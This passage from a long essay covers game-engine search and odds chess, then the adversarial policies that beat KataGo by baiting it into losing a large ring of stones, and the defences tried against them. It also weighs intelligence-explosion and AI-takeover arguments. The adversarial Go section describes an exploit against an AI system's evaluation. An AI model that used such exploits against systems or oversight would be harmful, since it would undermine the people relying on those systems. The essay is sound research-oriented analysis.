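Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone per year for three decades, though unevenly. In challenge matches against strong young players, the handicap programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but they also went three years without progress. Grace again attributed about half of the improvement to hardware, based on experiments in which doubling the computation gained around 100 Elo, with diminishing returns. In one experiment, MoGo with 64 playouts per move was about as strong as the weaker program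 FatMan with 1,024, so the better software needed about one-sixteenth as many playouts. The split between hardware and software over time is less certain, because many Go programs played on unknown hardware.

Neural networks changed Go programs after Grace's study. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that KataGo held a rank of 5 dan on the Online Go Server using a single processor core and one playout per move, and that older programs could not reach this rank even on large computing clusters. Christiano's second match therefore has no practical answer for KataGo and an older program. The first match is also hard to interpret, because KataGo's network came from training that would have been implausible on the older programs' computers.

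## What deeper search does not make up for

The matches described so far began from equal positions, or from openings that each side played once as White and once as Black. Chess players have long made games between unequal opponents interesting by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. Games at such *odds* show how large a material deficit better play can overcome.

### Playing without a queen, rook or knight

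In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14 at several odds. Titotal, rated roughly 1,100 on the FIDE scale, would win about one in 1.3 million ordinary games against it. Stockfish ran at its highest level on Lichess, with one second per move.

When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one of ten games. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two games out of four. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal took about 30 more games to win one. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

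The winning method was to exchange pieces. By the usual piece values, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, or 1.3 times as much material. After both sides exchange all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, or 1.5 times as much, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook helped less because it starts in the corner, and Stockfish could win material before the rook came into play.

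The value of a handicap also depends on the strength of the player who receives it. The post quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth around 1,000 Elo when the weaker player is near international master level (about 2,400), but only about 600 when a 2,400 player gives it to an 1,800 player. Weaker players more often lose the extra piece.

### Why perfect replies are the wrong assumption

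Stockfish is not at its best in these games. Suppose White is a rook down and has two moves to choose from. The quiet one gives an expected score of 10% whatever Black does. The other sets a trap, which gives 5% if Black finds the only good reply and 70% if not. Minimax values the trap at 5% and plays the quiet move. But if Black misses the good reply with probability p, the trap is worth

0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.70 × p

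which is more than 10% as soon as p exceeds 7.7%. In a discussion of titotal's experiment, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one reader argues that a strategy built on best play by both sides is a poor guide for a side that is hopelessly behind.

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search has the same problem, because it sends a growing share of its visits through the opponent's best reply. Kaufman, who runs a family of Leela Chess Zero programs for odds games on home computers, explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that a deeper search only finds that every move is hopeless, and then picks the one that would hold out longest against a program like Stockfish. The bots therefore searched 20,000 nodes per move when they started without a knight and 800 when they started without a queen.

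Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed the search so that it no longer assumes perfect replies. When the opponent is to move, the program follows the usual selection rule for a fixed number of visits and then freezes each reply's share. From then on, it chooses replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be. If 30% of the visits in the example have gone to Black's mistake when the program freezes the shares, the trap stays at about 24%, while an ordinary search would gradually lower it to 5%. The program still searches its own moves in the normal way, so more nodes improve its play without improving the imagined opponent's.

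Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

In the pathological games that Nau studied, deeper search spread the evaluation function's errors. At queen odds, deeper search is probably more accurate about best play, but the opponent will not play the best moves. A queen down, White is lost against correct replies, and no search can change that. But at 20,000 nodes the program won more than three times as often with a different assumption about the opponent, so much of its weakness at these odds came from the search.

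The Leela team has also changed the network, training it on games in which an earlier version of Leela gave a knight to a program that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Leela's resulting style is peculiar. In an example from Lichess, it retreats to avoid an exchange, even though this makes its position objectively worse. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the side giving odds often has to sacrifice a few pawns as well.

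### The odds matches

Before these changes, grandmasters usually beat programs that started without a knight. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon reports a 5–1 win against Komodo. Marcogio9 recounts that Dragon, a later version of Komodo, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters at 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move.

The table lists Leela's results since then, taken from Marcogio9, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and the reports discussed below the table. Time limits are for the human player, in minutes per game plus seconds per move. Leela usually took only a second or two per move.

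| Year | Leela plays without | Opponent | Time limit | Score (Leela first) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Knight | David Navara | Mostly 3 + 2 | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 + 10 | 15–3 |
| 2024 | Knight | Awonder Liang | Mostly 3 + 2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin (rated 2,473) | 60 + 30 | 3–4 after seven games |
| 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 14–2 |
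| 2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| 2025 | Rook | 17 players (average 2,166) | 90 + 30 | 22–9 |
| 2026 | Queen, for a knight | Jeffery Xiong (over 2,700 in blitz) | 3 + 1 | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Navara played Leela with a standard network, while Liang played it with the network trained for odds. At three minutes plus two seconds per move, Leela scored 1.5 out of 6 against Navara and 8 out of 10 against Liang. The number of games is small, but the later results are consistent with these. Nakamura was ranked second in the world in classical chess in early 2025. Kaufman (2025) notes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura even had the first move in eight of the 14 games at rook odds.

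*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, March 2026) described a prize for the first titled player to beat a bot that plays without its queen while the human plays without a knight. Nine international masters and several grandmasters played it at three minutes plus one second per move, and only Xiong outscored the bot. The next best score was 25–32. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, because it played for closed positions in which the human could hardly make progress without giving material back.

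How large a handicap a program can overcome depends largely on the time limit. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares Leela's games at rook odds under two time limits. Leela's performance rating was 2,909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, but only 2,321 when its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Kaufman now estimates that in long games, a player rated about 2,400 would break even with Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2,600 would do so at knight odds. Humans still need to play very accurately to win with the extra material. Nobody won a game at rook odds in Jerusalem with less than 97% accuracy by Lichess's measure, and some players lost with over 90%.

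In blitz, a human needs to be close to an international master to break even with Leela at queen odds. Titotal, rated 1,100, won about 90% of the games against Stockfish. Even if a slow game is worth 600 Elo to the human, as the Jerusalem comparison suggests for a rook, the break-even point against Leela would still be around 1,800. Titotal's results therefore reflect how Stockfish plays from behind as much as the value of a queen.

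A player who only wants a draw can also hold off the bot by blocking the position. After Nakamura's match, the forum member Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, rated 2,082, played 14 blitz games against Leela, which started each game without one of its rooks. He lost most of them but drew five. In the three drawn games he posted, he blocked the position with pawns and then repeated moves, and Leela could not break through. In one of them he moved his king back and forth until move 125.

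### A fortress

A *fortress* is a position in which the weaker side is far behind in material but the stronger side can't make progress. In the fortress below, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's (K for king, R for rook, P for pawn).

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  .  .  .  .  .  .  k  .
6  .  p  .  p  .  p  .  p
5  p  P  p  P  p  P  p  P
4  P  .  P  .  P  .  P  .
3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
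2  .  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
1  R  .  .  .  .  .  .  R
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White is two rooks ahead, yet the game is a draw. Every pawn is blocked by an enemy pawn, and none has anything to capture. The pawns fill the fifth rank, so the rooks can't get past them or attack a black pawn. White can offer a rook on b4, where two black pawns could take it, in the hope of opening a line. Black declines and keeps moving the king along the last two ranks, where nothing can attack it.

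By Shannon's formula, White is ahead by at least ten pawns. A network would probably give White a similar advantage, since two extra rooks win almost every ordinary game. Searching deeper doesn't correct this, because White still has two extra rooks after 10, 20 or 60 plies, and the program scores those positions as winning too. In this extreme case of the horizon effect, the score changes only when the search reaches the draw allowed after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, which can be 100 plies away.

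If Black never takes a rook, there are only about 270,000 positions, which Stockfish could visit in a fraction of a second, so the size of the tree is not the main difficulty. That figure counts 24 squares for White's king, 351 placements of the two rooks, 16 squares for Black's king, and either side to move. A program could prove the draw by checking that White can never leave this set of positions and that Black never has to. Ordinary search doesn't look for such a proof. It only passes the scores of the final positions back up the tree, so the mistake begins in the evaluation and the search cannot detect it.

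*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a similar position, in which White's extra rooks can move freely but accomplish nothing. Stockfish rates it as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the 50-move rule. Leela Chess Zero does no better, according to the post. The post also describes a puzzle with a fortress about ten moves into the calculation, where Stockfish's recommended line turned out to be a draw for the same kind of reason.

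In the comments, one reader explains why Stockfish's developers haven't fixed this. Methods for detecting fortresses exist, but the positions are rare, every change to Stockfish has to pass tests in self-play matches, and the added strength has not justified the extra code. The reader thinks a slightly weaker version of Stockfish could handle fortresses without much difficulty.

In reply, the post's author mentions composed chess problems whose solutions run to a couple of hundred moves. People can solve some of them because each move is forced once they see the idea, but a program fails because it has too many side branches to search.

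### Beating a superhuman Go program

Fortresses are rare, and an opponent can seldom force one. In Go, researchers found a weakness that an opponent can exploit in almost every game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how they trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary learned by AlphaZero's method, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Like the odds bots, it searched for moves that work against a particular fallible opponent.

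The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

Training against the corrected program produced a more serious attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

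The attack doesn't require skill at Go. The adversary loses to amateurs, who don't fall for the trick, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent this circle of wins. Even a modest human player knows how to save the ring, so the obstacle is not in the rules of Go.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help, and won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way.

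### How much more search helps

The researchers gave KataGo increasingly large searches, while the adversary kept to 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo with 4,096 visits is already far stronger than any human in ordinary games. With 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer and still loses most games to the adversary.

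KataGo's deficit shrank from about 620 Elo to 160 over 11 doublings of its search. It gained about 40 Elo per doubling, compared with around 200 for the same network in ordinary play. Few games were played at 10 million visits, so the true gain could be anywhere from 30 to 50 Elo per doubling. If the trend continued, KataGo would need about four more doublings to eliminate the deficit, and would then take most of a day per move.

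Search helps so little because the main fault is in the evaluation, and the search relies on the same network at every node. Averaging cancels errors that differ from position to position, but the network makes the same error about the ring in position after position. Until the search gets close enough to the capture to find it, extra visits mostly reinforce the wrong score.

### Defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games (0.08% at first) from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games to a new network using only 32 visits. But the researchers then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

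*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had by then run for longer. In the second, KataGo learned to beat an adversary before a new one trained against it, and this was repeated for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from how the usual type processes the board in small neighbourhoods. New or retrained adversaries beat all three often enough to show that the weakness remained.

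| Defended program | Visits per move | Best ring attack's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The 2022 network lost 82% of its games with a million visits, while the nine-round version won more than half of its games with a fifteenth as many visits. Search also worked better against some of the new attacks. One adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but its win rate levelled off at 4% against the same version at 4,096 visits.

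Another adversary, which did not rely on rings, got the December 2023 network to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position stops KataGo from taking one back. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it too worked less well against larger searches.

A person can easily defend against all the ring attacks because they look much alike. The networks evidently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general principle. The transformer's result suggests that KataGo's switch to transformers in August 2026 would not have removed the weakness by itself. Self-play is a more likely cause than the network's architecture, because a program that trains against itself rarely meets an opponent that plays very differently.

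Training against a known attack takes little computation, but over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. The researchers think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a full defence.

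## From game engines to expectations about superhuman intelligence

Programs now beat every human at chess, shogi and Go, so writers on AI often look to these games for clues about what a machine with superhuman general intelligence could do. The statistician I. J. Good expected such a machine to design even better machines, which would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". One argument against his prediction is based on chess ratings.

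### Felten's argument

The computer scientist Ed Felten published it in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. It has four steps:

1. Since the 1980s, computing power has grown exponentially, and so has the efficiency of chess algorithms, but the Elo ratings of the best programs have risen in almost a straight line.
2. Elo is the natural measure of skill at chess.
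3. Designing better machines may be like chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brings only linear growth in how well it designs other machines.
4. Machine intelligence would then grow barely faster than linearly.

Felten has no data for the third step. He writes that nobody can know for sure, but that his study of complexity theory (how the computation a problem requires grows with its size) makes the step very plausible. He therefore concludes only that an intelligence explosion is open to question, and that those who predict one have to explain why machine design would not have diminishing returns like those in chess.

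Felten states the growth law without deriving it. Let I be the machine's intelligence and T the time. If progress depends on the logarithm of intelligence, then

dI/dT = c × ln I

The time needed to reach a level I is the integral of 1/(c × ln I), which for large I is close to I/(c × ln I). Solving for I gives roughly

I = c × T × ln T

We can check this with c = 1. The derivative of T × ln T is ln T + 1, and the right-hand side of the first equation is ln(T × ln T) = ln T + ln ln T. For large T, ln T dominates both, so their ratio approaches one.

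The table compares this with two other assumptions. Intelligence starts at 10, and all three versions begin at the same speed. The length of a "year" is arbitrary.

| Intelligence reached | No feedback (constant speed) | Speed proportional to ln I | Speed proportional to I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 39 years | 24 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 430 years | 171 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | 434,000 years | 78,600 years | 50 years |

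Under Felten's assumption, self-improvement speeds up progress, but a machine still takes tens of thousands of years to reach a level it would reach in 50 years if progress were proportional to intelligence.

### Elo is a logarithm

The second step matters more than it seems to, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A lead of D points means odds of 10^(D/400) to one. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation gains E points. A player with computation C1 then leads a player with C2 by E × log10(C1/C2) points, so

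odds = (C1/C2)^k, where k = E/400

A straight line in Elo is therefore a power law in the odds of winning. The table gives k for three rates of gain. The highest comes from Jones's Hex networks, the middle one is close to Komodo's gain from its sixth doubling of thinking time, and the lowest is Stockfish 8's gain from its largest search.

| Elo gain | k | Odds with twice the computation | Computation needed for odds of ten to one |
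| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 per tenfold increase | 1.25 | 2.4 to 1 | 6.3 times as much |
| 70 per doubling | 0.58 | 1.5 to 1 | 53 times as much |
| 14 per doubling | 0.12 | 1.08 to 1 | 400 million times as much |

(These odds count a draw as half a win, and the 14 Elo is a noisy measurement.)

Felten's figures imply an exponent near the middle of this range. He estimates that chess ratings have historically grown by about 50 Elo per year and computing power by 60% per year. A gain of 50 Elo multiplies the odds by 1.33, so the odds double every 2.4 years. If faster computers were the only cause, the exponent k would be about 0.6. Better programs also contributed, so the exponent for hardware alone must be lower.

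The choice of scale can change the forecast completely. Suppose the ability to design machines grows like the odds of winning instead of like Elo. The growth equation becomes

dI/dT = c × I^k

With k = 0.12, intelligence grows roughly as T^1.1, almost as slowly as in Felten's version. With k = 0.58 it grows as about T^2.4, and with k = 1 it grows exponentially. With the Hex exponent of 1.25, it becomes infinite in a finite time. No real machine could follow that curve for long, but it is the explosion Felten wanted to rule out, and it comes from ratings that rise in a straight line. We can't tell from chess results which scale is right for machine design.

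Some readers made a similar objection, and Felten answered it in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He describes an alternative rating, "ExpElo", the exponential of Elo. It predicts the same results, using the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference, and on this scale chess programs have improved exponentially. Felten agrees that anyone can turn linear growth into exponential growth this way, or the reverse. He prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo wide.

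That is a good reason for using Elo to classify chess players, but it has no bearing on how much a better designer of machines could achieve. One commenter, Sami Liedes, argued that players can only be ranked, so any numerical rating is arbitrary and its growth rate proves nothing. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. This concession weakens his argument considerably, since chess was his main evidence.

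### Ceilings and error rates

Felten added that ratings would soon level off on either scale. Like Regan, he reasoned that a program that sometimes draws with a perfect opponent can't be rated far below it. A program that plays perfectly in half its games scores at least 25% against that opponent, so it is at most about 200 Elo weaker. Citing Regan's research, Felten put perfect play at around 3,600 and Stockfish at around 3,400, and expected ratings to keep rising for only a couple of years.

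Chess programs kept improving for much longer. Even in longer games, Stockfish 18 is rated about 350 Elo above Stockfish 8, the current version when Felten wrote in early 2018, so the ceiling is evidently more than 200 points above it.

Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* turns to tasks that do have a natural error rate. If a right answer is worth R, a wrong one W, and the error rate is e, the average value of an answer is

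R − e × (R − W)

Suppose people err 5% of the time, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A program whose error rate halves every year is no use until its error rate reaches 5%, when its answers are worth 0.95 on average. A year later they are worth 0.975, and the maximum is 1. Half of the possible improvement over people therefore arrives in the first year after the program matches them, so over a long period the benefit looks like a single step up.

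Felten acknowledges that better answers may make other tasks possible. The model also assumes that every answer stands alone. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an error rate of 5% gives a 0.6% chance of success, while 0.5% gives 61%. For such a task, most of the benefit comes years after the program has overtaken people at the individual steps. Another commenter pointed out that even a single step up in performance, if it happened in most human tasks, could change human life for good.

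### Small advantages and hard problems

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern answers two other critics, Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, who had also argued from computational complexity. Naam supposed that making a mind N times as intelligent takes N² times the work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then produce only √2, or 1.41, times the team's intelligence, which is about 70% of its own. (Gwern remarks that the AI could do better by copying itself.)

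Gwern identifies and rejects three assumptions behind such arguments: that most important tasks are so hard that a much more capable agent can solve only slightly larger problems, that solving slightly larger problems brings slightly larger rewards, and that such rewards make little difference in the long run.

Theorems about hard problems usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, but people can often settle for less. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Selective pruning in chess is a similar compromise.

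One player can be much better than another even when the computation a game requires grows exponentially. Go is hard in this sense for both people and programs, and programs now play it far better than people do. The theorems describe how the computation grows and leave out constant factors, such as how many positions a player can examine per second.

Gwern's examples of small advantages mostly come from contests. A runner wins by a fraction of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1% every year can make a fortune. In chess, he compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, probably the best program in 2016. With that difference, Komodo would be expected to score 94% per game. If every game had a winner, Carlsen would win about 6% of games but only about 0.2% of five-game matches. The two ratings come from separate lists and many of the games would be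 draws, so these numbers are only an illustration. The same reasoning applies within a game, where a slightly lower chance of a mistake on each move adds up over dozens of moves.

Whether a small advantage matters this much depends on the situation. A shipping company whose routes are 1% shorter saves about 1% of its fuel, and gains more only if it can take customers from its rivals. A large enough advantage in resources can also outweigh skill, as when strong human players with an extra rook are competitive with Leela in slow games. Gwern's reply shows that diminishing returns on a task don't have to mean small consequences, but it doesn't establish how large the consequences would be for any particular task.

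He makes the same point about brains. People have 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Each additional neuron presumably added less than the one before, but together they still produced a species that controls the planet.

### Yudkowsky's list

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, considered the logarithmic argument five years before Felten. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he describes the view that exponentially greater investments will produce only linear gains, then lists facts that might count for or against it.

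In chess, exponentially more computing power lets a fixed program search linearly deeper, which seems to raise its Elo rating linearly. This somewhat overstates the returns, because later measurements show the gains shrinking. But programs also improved faster than hardware. Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 on a home computer that performed 2.4 billion floating-point operations per second, while Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 with 11.8 billion. The comparison probably overstates the improvement in software, because Deep Blue did most of its searching on special chess chips that this measure presumably leaves out.

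Returns for other items on the list don't look logarithmic at all. People have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and seem to get much more than four times the practical benefit. Evolving from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as evolving from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the computing power of its chips also grew exponentially and doubled faster. Returns may be even worse in science than in chess, because the number of papers grows exponentially while the amount of change per decade may not grow at all.

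Yudkowsky concludes that no single law describes the returns to thinking, so choosing chess as the model for self-improving AI is as arbitrary as choosing computer chips. He proposes modelling the causes of progress instead. For chess, these would be computing power and the time that programmers of a given intelligence spend on the software.

He uses chips to show why the causes matter. Computer speeds doubled about every 18 months while the researchers' brains stayed the same. Suppose the researchers were themselves programs running on the newest computers. After the first doubling they would think twice as fast, so the next would take nine months, the one after that four and a half, and

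18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

If y is the research time the researchers have experienced and e^y is the speed of their computers, then dy/dt = e^y. The speed is then 1/(c − t), which becomes infinite at time c. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the speed to become infinite, since physical limits would stop the growth. He argues that if making chips gets harder as quickly as Felten's kind of argument requires, human engineers should not have been able to improve them exponentially either.

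Felten and Yudkowsky make different assumptions about what a faster or more intelligent machine does, and in chess both are partly right. A computer that is twice as fast finds the same move in half the time, which doubles its output. If it instead spends the same time looking for a better move, it may gain only a few dozen Elo. The effect of faster thinking on research depends on whether researchers mainly need better ideas or more results of the same quality, and on how long they have to wait for experiments.

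Board games also provide a limited example of self-improvement in AlphaZero's training loop, where the search and the network make each other stronger. In Jones's Hex experiments, this loop raised ratings until play was perfect, without runaway improvement. But the loop adjusted only the network, while people supplied the computers and the learning method, and a game has a maximum score. An AI system that designed better chips or learning methods would be changing what stayed fixed in Hex.

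### Crossing the human range

Good's explosion would also require machines to progress quickly from ordinary human ability to far beyond it. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses a common reason for expecting this. The gap between a mouse and an average person seems far larger than that between an average person and Einstein, so a machine that had crossed the first gap should soon cross the second.

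Chess programs took decades to progress from beginner level to surpassing the best humans. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first complete chess program to 1957 and estimates its rating at about 800 Elo, a beginner's level. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish rating list, above the best human rating. That gain of about 2,100 points took 49 years, or 40 if the period ends with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The dates are approximate, because AI Impacts found no source for the rating of 800 and the Swedish list has its own scale.

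Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found similar gradual progress in Go and poker, and in backgammon over about two decades. She reasoned that if programs cross the human range slowly at one task after another, a general AI system would probably also need some time to get from the simplest paid work to AI research.

But these periods depend on how fast people improved the programs and computers, as well as on how wide the human range is. When Grace wrote, Go programs were still weaker than the best players after decades of gradual progress, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol the following year. In chess, AlphaZero went from random play to beating Stockfish in four hours. It relied on decades of earlier research and thousands of specialised chips, so the four hours are not comparable with the 49 years. But it does show that a program can cross the human range quickly once a good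 method and enough computation are available.

Grace also suggested that human-like thinking might gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Brain size varies between people with a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so an increase of seven standard deviations in size predicts an increase of roughly two in intelligence. With some further guesses about how much intelligence affects chess, Grace estimated a gain of about 300 Elo per doubling of brain size, compared with 30 to 60 per doubling of hardware for chess programs. These gains correspond to odds exponents of about 2.5 for brain size and 0.25 to 0.5 for hardware.

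She called the calculation very rough. A correlation among people whose brains differ slightly in size doesn't show what doubling brain size would do, and people with larger brains may differ in other ways that affect their intelligence. The estimate is still a useful warning that the exponent measured for one kind of program may be far off for another kind of mind.

### Known rules and exact simulation

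Felten's third step applies results from chess to machine design, but chess has unusual properties. A program can compute exactly what position each move leads to. It can try a move, take it back and try another, millions of times per second. When the game ends, the rules determine who has won. Alpha-beta search needs the first two properties, and training by self-play needs all three. Real tasks often lack at least one.

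This weakens any forecast based on chess, including Felten's. Some sceptics think it makes superhuman intelligence less useful outside games than inside them. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that the advantage of superior information processing shrinks as plans get longer, because the world is partly chaotic. They compare this to weather forecasting, where elaborate models do much better than simple rules a few days ahead but hardly better a few weeks ahead.

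A simple calculation supports the comparison. Suppose a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error has grown to a size L. With an initial error of e, the forecast lasts

2 × log2(L/e) days

Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 20 days. As with search depth in chess, exponentially more effort extends the horizon linearly.

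Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will make a much better engineer than chief executive, because an engineer's design can be tested on its own merits, while a company's strategy may take years to evaluate. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average and the chief executives of large companies only 0.85, though the executives earned about three times as much. They argue that if better information processing helped much with long-term strategy, companies would pick their leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers.

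The test scores are weak evidence about machines. People differ little in ability compared with the range of possible minds, so luck, experience and personality may decide who runs companies, even if a far more capable planner would have a large advantage. One reader of the essay also doubted that engineers and scientists work on short-term goals. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

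Limits on prediction also matter less to a player who can change plans. Chess programs search again after every move and gain their advantage a little at a time. Barak and Edelman could accept this, because they compare an AI system that has long-term goals with people who use AI tools for every short-term task, not with unaided humans. If those tools are nearly as good as the independent system at each step, the system has no decisive advantage. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can keep up with their tools when choosing among the tools' suggestions.

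Part of Barak and Edelman's essay is out of date on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its results. They expected the method to have trouble with long tasks. If each of 50 steps has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.5% of attempts earn a reward to learn from. Games are easier because they have few legal moves and a program can restart from any position. They wrote that the method had had very limited success outside such settings, but it has since become a major part of training language models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after their initial training. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

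### Knowledge that no simulation supplies

The journalist Timothy Lee makes a different objection in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, from his newsletter Understanding AI. He writes that better algorithms and more computing power can always improve a chess program because chess has perfect information and simple rules. For most important tasks, he argues, knowledge matters at least as much, and knowledge of one field, such as French literature, doesn't help in another, such as rocket design.

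Lee imagines a student who reaches the frontier of physics after reading 20 textbooks. Another 180 would not make her superhuman, because they contain little she doesn't already know. New knowledge comes from slow trial and error in the physical world, such as Thomas Edison's tests of 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament. Lee therefore suspected that AI would level off near human ability on many tasks.

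The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Lee was criticising, told him that a more intelligent designer could avoid some of the testing. If one design works only when an uncertain quantity has exactly the right value, a better designer may find another that works for any value. A reader of the essay objected that chess needs knowledge as well. People learned from experience, not from the rules, that a rook is worth five pawns.

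Results from games support both Lee and the reader. In chess, knowledge could replace a great deal of search, and KataGo with ten million visits per move still lost to a simple attack that its network evaluated incorrectly. But AlphaZero, which had no library of chess knowledge, could produce its own through self-play because chess can be simulated exactly with very little computation. Lee's limit should therefore apply mainly where nobody can easily simulate the task or check the answers.

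### Proofs and research papers

Mathematics is a test of this. Like chess, it has exact rules, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. But a proof has no fixed length, each step can be almost anything, and nobody has a formula for scoring a half-finished proof as Shannon scored a chess position. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) mentions an OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

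These proofs can't be summaries of what people already knew, so AI did not level off at the limit of human knowledge in mathematics. They also count against Myhrvold's argument, which Gwern criticises, that anyone able to make progress on the hardest computational problems would always have work, at least for now. A system that was good enough at choosing where to look could solve some long-standing problems.

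We can learn much less from game engines about tasks where success is hard to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, patients will still have to wait for clinical trials.

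The rejected papers are important for Felten's argument because an intelligence explosion requires AI to do AI research. Some of that research is easy to check. For example, researchers can test whether a faster training program produces an equally good model in less time. It is harder to judge which questions are worth studying. An AI system that excelled only at the easily checked work could still speed up progress a lot, until choosing questions became the bottleneck. AI models keep changing, so it matters that Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, found that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

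### A sudden improvement in prediction

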